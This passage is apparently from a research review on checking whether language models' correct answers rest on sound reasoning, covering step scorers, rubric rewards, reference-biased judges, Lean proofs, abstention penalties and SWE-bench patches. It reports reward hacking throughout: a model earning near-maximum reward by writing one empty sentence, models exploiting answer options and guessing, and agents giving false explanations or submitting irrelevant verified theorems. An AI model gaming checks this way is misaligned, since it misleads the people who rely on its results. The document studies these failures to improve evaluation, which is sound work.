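Ren and colleagues reply that they classify a method by its role in the solution. They consider a search legitimate if it covers all the possibilities or if experts accept it as a way to solve that problem. They give two examples from chemistry in which a model tried out substances. In one, the model first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. In the other, it recalled thallium sulphate and checked that thallium makes up 81% of its mass, as the question required. It did not calculate the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had not shown that its answer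 was the only one that fitted.

This reply is convincing for the thallium salt but less so for the six primes. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so finding six primes that multiply to the given number proves the answer. Ren and colleagues can still object that the model bypassed the number theory the question was meant to test, but taking the sixth root and testing nearby primes looks like a sensible intended method. Because of cases like this, the measured rates depend partly on what experts think a problem is meant to test.

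The same approach would make little sense for questions that test recall. An early version of the researchers' detector flagged 75.5% of the solutions to general knowledge questions, even though those questions required remembering the answer.

### Working backwards from answer options

Multiple-choice questions make some shortcuts much easier. Suppose a question asks for a solution of x³ − 2x = 21 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model can substitute each number and find that 3 works, without knowing how to solve a cubic equation. The substitution is valid, but the model might fail to find the answer without the options.

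Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. Some gain from options is inevitable, because a model can guess. If a model answers a share *f* of questions correctly without options and guesses among *k* options on the rest, its expected score is:

f + (1 − f) / k

A model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four options by guessing on the rest. If it scores 90%, the options have added 20 points beyond guessing. Raman and colleagues measure exploitation by this excess.

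Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and nearly every model gained more than guessing would explain. Of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, only about 23% were explained by picking the option closest to a calculated answer. Some of the gain came from the options themselves, since Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance even without seeing the questions.

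Scoring could still explain part of the difference. A letter is easy to check, but a program had to check the free-text answers by comparing numbers and formulas. It rejected answers with too many significant figures if the extra digits were wrong. Any false rejections would have lowered only the free-text scores and made the options look more helpful than they were.

Adding more difficult wrong options did not reliably stop models from exploiting the answer options. Reasoning models exploited the ten options per question in MMLU-Pro more than other models exploited the four in the original MMLU. Replacing one option with "No other option is correct" helped more, because the right answer was sometimes missing, which made elimination riskier. Scores are also more informative when a model reasons before it sees the options and then has to pick a letter without further reasoning. *Reasoning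 Models Are Test Exploiters*, the ICML 2026 version, adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made.

### Whether training on answers improves reasoning

Training with verifiable rewards gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful proof, so it might be expected to teach models to guess. Wen and colleagues argue that it usually improves reasoning instead, because sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often. Let α be the probability that a response with sound reasoning has the right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, and *c* the share of responses with sound reasoning. With large groups of responses, the average advantages under GRPO are:

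sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ
unsound reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training favours sound reasoning on average whenever α is greater than β. For example, if *c* is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the average advantage is about +1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for unsound reasoning. The difference α − β is the *J* of the answer check as a test of the reasoning.

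However, an average over all unsound reasoning is a poor guide to any particular shortcut. In this example, 41% of responses earn the reward. Any shortcut that succeeds more often than that has a positive advantage, so training reinforces it. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger's effect depends on the quality of the responses that contain it. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that training can reinforce faulty reasoning if a model's existing biases often lead to right answers.

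In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 32B with a version trained on 17,000 maths problems by rewarding only correct answers. On pass@K (the same measure as pass@N), the original model caught up with the trained one after enough attempts. Other researchers had seen this pattern and concluded that such training only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one response with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on this measure even with 1,024 attempts. Its lead was less pronounced on MATH-500 and another contest set, and it showed no improvement on a benchmark with many physics problems.

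This result depends on how well the study judged the reasoning. An 8B model from DeepSeek read each response three times, and the researchers calculated results for responses that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times. They argue that requiring three passes makes false acceptances rare, because it reduces their rate from *a* to *a*³. This assumes the errors are independent, but Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from the same judge share most of their errors.

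Wen and colleagues also checked some verdicts by hand, mainly where the original model had occasionally found the right answer but the judge had rejected its reasoning. They agreed with those rejections, but their checks do not measure how often the judge accepted faulty reasoning from the trained model. Zhou and colleagues found that judges have more trouble spotting stronger models' errors, so some of the trained model's apparent improvement could come from mistakes that are harder to notice.

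A second experiment relies less on the judge. The researchers trained fresh copies of the original model on solutions written at different stages of reinforcement learning. Copies trained on later solutions did better, and the copy trained on the final model's solutions almost matched that model on AIME. This is good evidence that the solutions became more useful. The comparison between stages counted only final answers. A separate comparison, between copies trained on the original model's solutions and copies trained on the final model's, also used CoT-Pass@K, which depends on a judge.

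Even in the main study, the improvement was incomplete. After about 400 training steps, the model almost always gave the right answer to many of the training questions, but the judge still found reasoning errors in roughly 30% of the correctly answered responses to a typical question. Training on answers alone cannot correct these errors once every response to a question earns the reward.

Wang and colleagues tested two models on 90 AIME problems. A small Qwen maths model trained only on answer rewards had flawed reasoning in 7 of its 27 correct responses (25.9%), compared with 4 of 25 (16.0%) for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The difference is too small to establish much. It also does not contradict Wen and colleagues' finding, though it may seem to, because they compared a trained model with its untrained starting point, not with a version trained in another way.

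### When an unsupported answer matters

If someone needs the prime factors of a number and can multiply them to check, it does not matter whether the model derived, guessed or remembered them. The reasoning matters more when the answer is used as evidence of something else, such as whether the model can identify unknown compounds. A model that recognises a thallium salt from memory may fail on a compound it has never seen.

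Unsupported answers can also get into training data. Developers often generate many solutions and keep those with the right answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem properly in 10% of its attempts and guesses the right answer in another 5%. A third of the solutions kept are then guesses. Wang and colleagues warn that models trained on such data may learn answers without learning how to derive them. Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that the harm has limits. Even solutions that their judge marked as faulty became better training material as reinforcement learning progressed, perhaps because most of the steps were sound.

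The risk is greatest when people apply the reasoning to new cases, where a list of train names like those Helff and colleagues found is useless. Eulig (2026), in the workshop paper *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, describes a similar problem in simulated physics research. AI agents had to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by when their light reached a detector in ice. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two other models, the agent got a result that held up on its own data but defended it with a false or overly general explanation.

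Three of the agents measured the share of light that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's total duration. At a distance of 10 metres, the average was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the measure separated them well. It worked because electron events produced more light, including a few late arrivals that stretched the total duration, so most of the light fell into the first quarter. The agents all wrongly attributed the difference to a sharper initial burst of light from electrons. Muons produce the sharper burst, with a share of 0.37 in the first nanosecond, compared with 0.17 for electrons. At 25 metres, the agents' measure was 0.51 for both particles and no longer separated them.

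Eulig proposes testing an agent's claim under conditions the agent did not examine. This check required no reference answer and caught the claims that were too general. To catch the others, Eulig had to recalculate the results with a measure already known to work, which would not be available for a new discovery. Together, the two checks flagged all seven cases, but Eulig tested them only on this small set of runs.

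## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

To catch correct answers that the model's reasoning doesn't support, developers can score each step of a solution, grade the whole solution against a rubric, test the model on variants of the problem, or require a proof that a computer can verify.

### Scoring each step

A step scorer, usually called a process reward model, is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. It learns from solutions in which people or other models have marked every step. Lightman and colleagues made an early case for this approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues note in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) that such research established that step labels are a better training signal than final-answer labels.

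Good step labels are hard to get, though. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of marked steps, are wrong. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and, separately, a pair of language models look for the first wrong step in the same solutions. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

The step scores have to be reduced to one number to serve as a reward. Skywork's scorers estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the last score is used as the reward. A scorer from Qwen looks for the first error, so the lowest score is used. If three steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the reward is 0.8 with Skywork's rule and 0.4 with Qwen's.

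Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested both kinds. Rewording solutions rarely changed a score by more than 0.1, so style seemed not to affect the scorers. They were less reliable at judging content. For instance, the Qwen scorer often gave a solution a high score even after the researchers attached it to an unrelated question.

The researchers then trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems with the step scores as its only reward. With a Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see what the model had learned, they reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rewording. The share of the gain that disappeared was:

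(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

The remaining 57% may not have come from better reasoning, since the model still got almost every problem wrong. The earlier test probably missed the scorer's sensitivity to style because it used ordinary solutions, which lacked the phrasings the model learned in training.

With the Qwen scorer, the model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes, and it earned close to the maximum reward. The reward was the lowest score given to any step, so adding steps could only reduce it. This scorer had resisted a direct search for token strings that would raise its scores, so passing that kind of test does not show that a scorer is safe to train with.

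AIME problems are far too hard for a model this small, so the low accuracy is weak evidence by itself. But step scorers have also failed as rewards on easier problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Agrawal in which a model's GSM8K score fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that step rewards based on judges, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty all failed to give a useful training signal. The rewards that looked plausible for linear algebra and for logic also differed greatly from each other.

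Algebra software can check some steps without a trained scorer, and style does not affect its results. *Catch It Where It Happens* describes a system that tests equations as a model writes them. The system raised the accuracy of a 30B Qwen3 model on a set of symbolic maths problems from 62.4% to 68.0%, with only 6% more tokens. But it checks each equation separately and cannot detect whether a step follows from the problem, so a model that misreads the question and then calculates correctly will pass every check.

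### Grading the solution against a rubric

A rubric for a maths problem lists what a valid solution has to establish. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tests whether training on rubric scores produces sounder reasoning than training on answers alone.

The researchers first studied how a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. They took a 4B Qwen3 model that had been rewarded in training only for correct final answers, and had four annotators read its solutions to about 170 problems. The annotators found six types of failure.

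| Type of failure | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then stating a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproven assumptions | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
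| Errors that don't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Miracle steps are the more serious failure, because a solution that forgets to rule out x = 0 can be fixed with one extra sentence, but a miracle step has no reasoning behind it to fix. The researchers suspect that miracle steps come from memorized answers. When they made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers in 83% of the miracle-step cases and 63% of the others. Answers that are easy to guess could produce a similar pattern, so this result is at most suggestive.

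To build the rubric checker, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem. Each rubric had to accept any valid method and require a justification for each important step. Gemini then used the rubrics to score sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a 4B model learned to reproduce those scores. The finished checker detected flawed solutions better than the alternatives. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a step scorer and 0.55 for a 4B judge that had only a list of the failure types. Still, 17.6% of the solutions that the rubric checker gave full marks were flawed.

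The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3 4B for 200 steps, one with answer rewards and one with rubric scores. The table shows how many AIME 2024 problems each copy solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, with Gemini judging the reasoning.

| Reward | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, and unchecked conditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer and left more room for small mistakes.

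Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so it might have favoured the rubric-trained model. A comparison with human labels showed no sign of this. Gemini passed 1 of 153 flawed solutions from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the other model, and it wrongly flagged about 17% of the sound solutions from each. A larger concern is that a problem counts as solved if just one of 1,024 solutions is accepted, so even a judge that rarely passes flawed solutions could inflate both figures in the last column.

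It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from penalising bad reasoning. The rubric gives partial credit for a nearly correct solution, while the answer reward gives it none, so the rubric-trained model had more to learn from. And 200 steps may be too few for a model to find a weakness in the checker, since in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model began to exploit a fine-tuned judge only after about 450 steps.

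### How knowing the answer affects a judge

A judge that grades reasoning often has the reference answer too. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether having the answer helps it find flaws. They collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the working. Eight judges then had to determine whether each solution contained an error and, if so, where it first occurred.

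Giving the judges the reference answer raised their average *J* for detecting errors from 0.27 to 0.59. But nearly all the additional errors they found were in solutions with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 29.9 points. For the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, the share fell by 8.3 points, which could be due to chance. The prompt had warned the judges that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

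The judges were mostly comparing answers. A program that flags every solution whose answer differs from the reference, without reading the working, would have a *J* of 0.78 on this set. That is higher than the judges' average, but the program would find none of the 24.

In another experiment, the researchers left the solutions unchanged but gave the judges false reference answers. When the false reference matched a solution's wrong answer, the judges were much less likely to find the error. They flagged 65.9 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true reference, and 38.9 points fewer than with no reference. Strong judges were affected too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions without a reference but only 19.2% with the false one. In 177 cases, a judge had located the exact error without a reference. When given the false reference, it passed the solution in 55.4%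 of those cases.

False references also made judges report errors in sound solutions. The share of these solutions flagged as wrong rose by 58.0 percentage points, and in 82.9% of the new cases the judge identified an intermediate step as the error.

The same can happen with real benchmarks. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had wrong reference answers. It is probably safer to have the judge assess the reasoning without seeing the reference answer, and to check the final answer against the reference separately.

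### When a flaw matters

Only two of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. Eight had an error in an approach that the model abandoned or corrected, seven had a mistake in a side remark, and seven had a numerical or algebraic error that did not change the conclusion.

In one of the two serious cases, the model had to say, among other things, whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

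The number is so low partly because of what the study counted. The labels recorded the earliest false statement, whether or not anything depended on it, so they included many harmless slips. They did not count missing proofs or plausible but unsupported claims, so a model that guessed the answer and said nothing false would have no errors recorded. Ren and colleagues do count such gaps, which helps explain why they found shortcuts in over a third of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam. The people who settled the labels also knew the reference answers, so they may have overlooked some errors.

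When serious flaws are rare, most of a judge's warnings can be false alarms. Researchers saw this when they looked for misconceptions behind students' correct answers on the maths platform Eedi. A leading language model detected 84% of the misconceptions, compared with 57% for an older, fine-tuned model, but even the best model raised about four false alarms for each real detection. If 5% of correct answers hide a misconception, a judge that detects 84% of these will produce that ratio by wrongly flagging only 18% of the rest. A teacher with a large class would have to reread many sound answers to find the few that hide a misconception.

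### Changing the problem

In the Eedi study, 71% of the misconceptions that models missed came from two types of question where a wrong method happens to give the right answer. Changing the numbers in the question could expose such a method. For example, someone who gets 1/4 from 16/64 by cancelling the sixes will get 3/4 from 36/64, but the correct answer is 9/16.

Giving a model variants of a problem tests whether it can solve that kind of problem, regardless of the reasoning it writes down. That written reasoning may not be the reasoning the model used. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working.

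Each variant needs its own reference answer. A program can calculate these for simple word problems, but an olympiad problem may have no obvious variant of the same difficulty. The model may also use a different method on the second attempt, so a failure does not prove that its first solution was unsound. Some faulty methods also give the right answer on every variant. For example, a model that always assumes the largest triangle is equilateral will still be correct if the variants change only the triangle's perimeter.

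A related test changes the solution instead of the problem. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes altering one important step and having a model produce an answer from the altered working. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the step probably did not support it. The method combines this test with step scores and agreement between repeated attempts. The paper specifies a study to test the method but reports no results.

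### Formal proof

A formal proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps. Fluent wording cannot influence it, and any gap makes the proof fail. Formal proofs used to take experts a long time, but *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers.

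A person or a model has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel can't check that translation. It checks only that the proof proves the formal statement. Small details can change the statement's meaning. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates models' answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

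In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, but some were false alarms, and the same fault can appear in several versions. In 398 cases, the software proved that something was wrong. More than half of those cases came from ProverBench, mostly because its files contained axioms or placeholders that a model could cite instead of proving anything.

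Faulty statements can lower or raise a score. After the researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove, one proving model solved three of them and another solved two, where both had previously solved none. Other statements were too easy because they were weaker than the problems they represented. Models scored lower on a corrected version of the benchmark ProofNet. Research problems can have the same weakness. The AI system Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a formal version that was easier than the one Erdős had intended.

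If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them and the proof is worthless. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about Fresnel integrals whose translation back into ordinary mathematics appeared faithful, but reviewing the proof showed that the assumptions could not all be true. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

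A correct proof can also establish something other than the main claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, discusses the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an AI agent submitted 21 verified theorems, none of which contributed to the result it was supposed to prove.

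The kernel and the programs around it can have bugs. In older versions of Lean, a command called `apply?` could report success without a properly checked proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs depended on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

Language models can help compare formal statements with the originals, but they raise many false alarms here too. In the benchmark audit, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known translation errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. That is about three false alarms for each real error it flagged, so a person still has to review the warnings.

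Another option is to have a model look for mistakes in the formalisation. For *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the researchers wrote results from earlier papers into Lean as assumptions. They then gave GPT-6 Astra several hours to find a counterexample to any of these assumptions, or to prove a stronger theorem than they believed possible. Success at either could reveal a mistake. The model did not prove the stronger theorem, but it found false claims in two of the sources. The researchers then began replacing the assumptions with formal proofs and checked the statements of the main results by hand.

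## What a pass or fail verdict leaves out

A pass or fail verdict records only whether a response met one standard, however accurate the checker is. A Lean proof with one missing lemma fails just as a page of nonsense does, and a proof that passes may be impossible for a person to follow. A response gets no credit for partial progress or for admitting uncertainty, and the verdict doesn't measure how clear or safe the response is or, for code, how easy it is to maintain.

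Most obviously, a pass or fail verdict ignores partial progress. A student who sets up a physics problem correctly and makes a mistake in the last line would get most of the marks in an exam, but an answer checker gives the same work 0. The verdict also ignores clarity. The model that learned to answer in Chinese to pass Egashira and colleagues' checker earned the full reward, but its responses would be little use to an English reader.

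Safety can depend on how a model behaves while it works on a task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. Hidden instructions forbid the assistant to reveal such keys or to mention the rule. The assistant refused to paste the key but broke the second instruction by citing the rule as its reason. A check for leaked keys would pass this response. A language model judge also passed it, although the researchers had asked the judge specifically about the hidden instructions.

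### Scoring "I don't know"

Under 1/0 scoring, "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess that is right with probability *p* scores *p* on average, so guessing never does worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that benchmarks therefore encourage models to make things up. They first made this argument in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). One of their examples is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

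They propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty has to be:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold *t* of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the second penalty as 2.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points from answering and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure can expect 0.2 points and should answer. In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues created the same incentive by awarding 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

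The choice of score can decide whether a developer adopts a safer method. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced GPT-5's correct answers from 49% to 42%, but it also cut its wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. The method looks worse by accuracy alone, yet it raises the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 if each wrong answer loses a point.

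The four leading models in this experiment abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored better by never answering. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a model that never answers could therefore top a ranking with such penalties, and recommends reporting the abstention rate next to the score. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that their three categories do not cover hedged answers such as "I would guess".

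### Whether models follow the threshold

A model that abstains often may still not follow the scoring rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

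The threshold might have had little effect because small models cannot estimate their own chances of being correct. To test this, Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. The threshold still had almost no effect. This may not be true of larger models, since those in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold.

Models may also treat equivalent incentives differently. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 70%. A developer could set the same threshold by changing either the reward for abstaining or the penalty for errors, but Moon reports that the models in that study responded far more to the reward than to the penalty.

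A program can apply the threshold instead, by asking the model for an answer and a confidence, then discarding the answer if the confidence is too low. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that this can improve scores when models keep answering despite high penalties. But the confidence has to be accurate, and a correction that works on one kind of question may fail on another. Moon adjusted models' confidence estimates using one trivia dataset and applied them to a second. At a threshold of 0.75, this scored worse than offering "I abstain" as a reply.

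### Training for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to follow the threshold, but an early attempt by Wu and colleagues failed. They varied the threshold during training and set the penalty to match, yet the model made about the same number of errors at every threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to how GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses are right, six are wrong and none abstains. The right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions retain some information about the penalty's size, and such groups were rare.

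He and colleagues removed the division. Without it, questions with high thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 at a threshold of 0.99. To prevent this, they multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − *t*)ᵇ and raised *b* from 0 to 1 during training. When *b* is 1, a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. The factor is always positive, so multiplying by it does not change when a model should answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this bounded version for scoring as well as training.

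The method worked on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. When the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

Another approach is to score the model's stated confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the lowest expected score by stating its true probability of being right. But a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get a perfect score, so training also needs a reward for correct answers.

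### Code that passes its tests

Tests can show that a patch works, but not that a project's developers would want it in their code. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified, namely scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

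The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, without knowing who had written each one. The projects had already accepted all 47, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The gap also seemed to be growing over time, but that trend depended on which models METR included.

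Some rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these errors. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had considerably more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did.

The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. Human patches averaged about 90%, so many of those they rejected probably needed only small changes. Even when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a pass, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so fussiness about details probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

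The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had one attempt and could not respond to a review, as human developers usually can. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

### When every response gets the same verdict

In training, pass or fail also discards information about which failed attempts were better. The loss is complete under GRPO when all the responses in a group get the same verdict. For a group of eight independent responses and a correct checker, the probability of this is:

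p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

The chance that all eight responses in a group get the same verdict is below 1% when the model is right half the time, 43% when it is right 10% of the time, and 92% when it is right 1% or 99% of the time. A model therefore learns least from questions that are much too hard or too easy for it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a variant of GRPO called DAPO filters out groups with identical verdicts. This avoids useless updates but does not recover any information from the responses.

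Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, supplement the pass or fail verdict with a score from a reward model, a language model trained to rate responses on a continuous scale. They first tested whether the reward model could replace rules, using 750 responses to maths problems with hard-to-check answers. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of correct responses and no wrong ones. At its most lenient setting, the reward model accepted 91.7% of correct responses but also 46.4% of wrong ones. Its highest *J* across the four settings they tried was 0.51, compared with 0.68 for the rule-based checker.

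Simply blending the two scores made training unstable. Their method, HERO, instead uses the graded score only to rank responses that have the same verdict. Let *s* be the reward model's score, rescaled so that it runs from 0 to 1 among those responses. The rewards are:

failed: −α + 2αs
passed: 1 − β + 2βs

If α and β are both 0.1, failed responses receive between −0.1 and 0.1, and passed ones receive between 0.9 and 1.1. A failed response therefore always ranks below one that passed, however high its graded score.

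On problems with hard-to-check answers, a 4B Qwen3 model scored 66.3% with HERO, 57.1% with rules alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. A language model graded the answers, so the scores contain some grading errors.

Small reward differences can have large effects on training. If every response fails and the training program divides by the standard deviation, a reward spread of 0.2 produces advantages as large as a spread of 2 would. The model would then learn strongly from differences in the reward model's scores for wrong answers, including any differences due to style.

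### Graded scores from a judge

A judge can also give a graded score directly, but many responses then end up with the same whole number. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, avoid most of these ties by using the probability the judge assigns to each possible score:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + k × P(k)

Suppose a judge gives one response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another response a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 3 with probability 0.1. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the average scores are 4.4 and 3.9.

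Kwok and colleagues found that a finer scoring scale separated good solutions from bad ones more clearly. Judging repeatedly and scoring several criteria separately also helped. Using the method to pick the best of several candidate solutions gave scores of 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, which tests agents on command-line tasks. As a training reward, the method helped models learn from fewer attempts in robotics and maths.

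The SWE-bench result shows that graded scores can help find patches that pass the tests, but not whether maintainers would prefer those patches, because the benchmark counts only test results. Finer scores also cannot correct a judge's consistent bias, such as a tendency to score long answers higher.

### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Open-ended work, such as medical advice or a research report, often has no single reference answer. A rubric for such work lists separate criteria, as the rubrics for mathematical reasoning do, and gives each a weight. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. A common formula for the reward adds the weights of the desired properties that are present and the undesired properties that are absent, then divides the sum by the total weight.

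Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming a dangerous drug interaction, 3 for advising the patient to see a doctor, and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. A response that names the interaction but mentions neither a doctor nor antibiotics earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

Each criterion gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 criteria that people had labelled for research reports and coding sessions. The models' main errors were crediting responses that provided only part of the required evidence and adding requirements that the rubric did not contain, such as specific wording.

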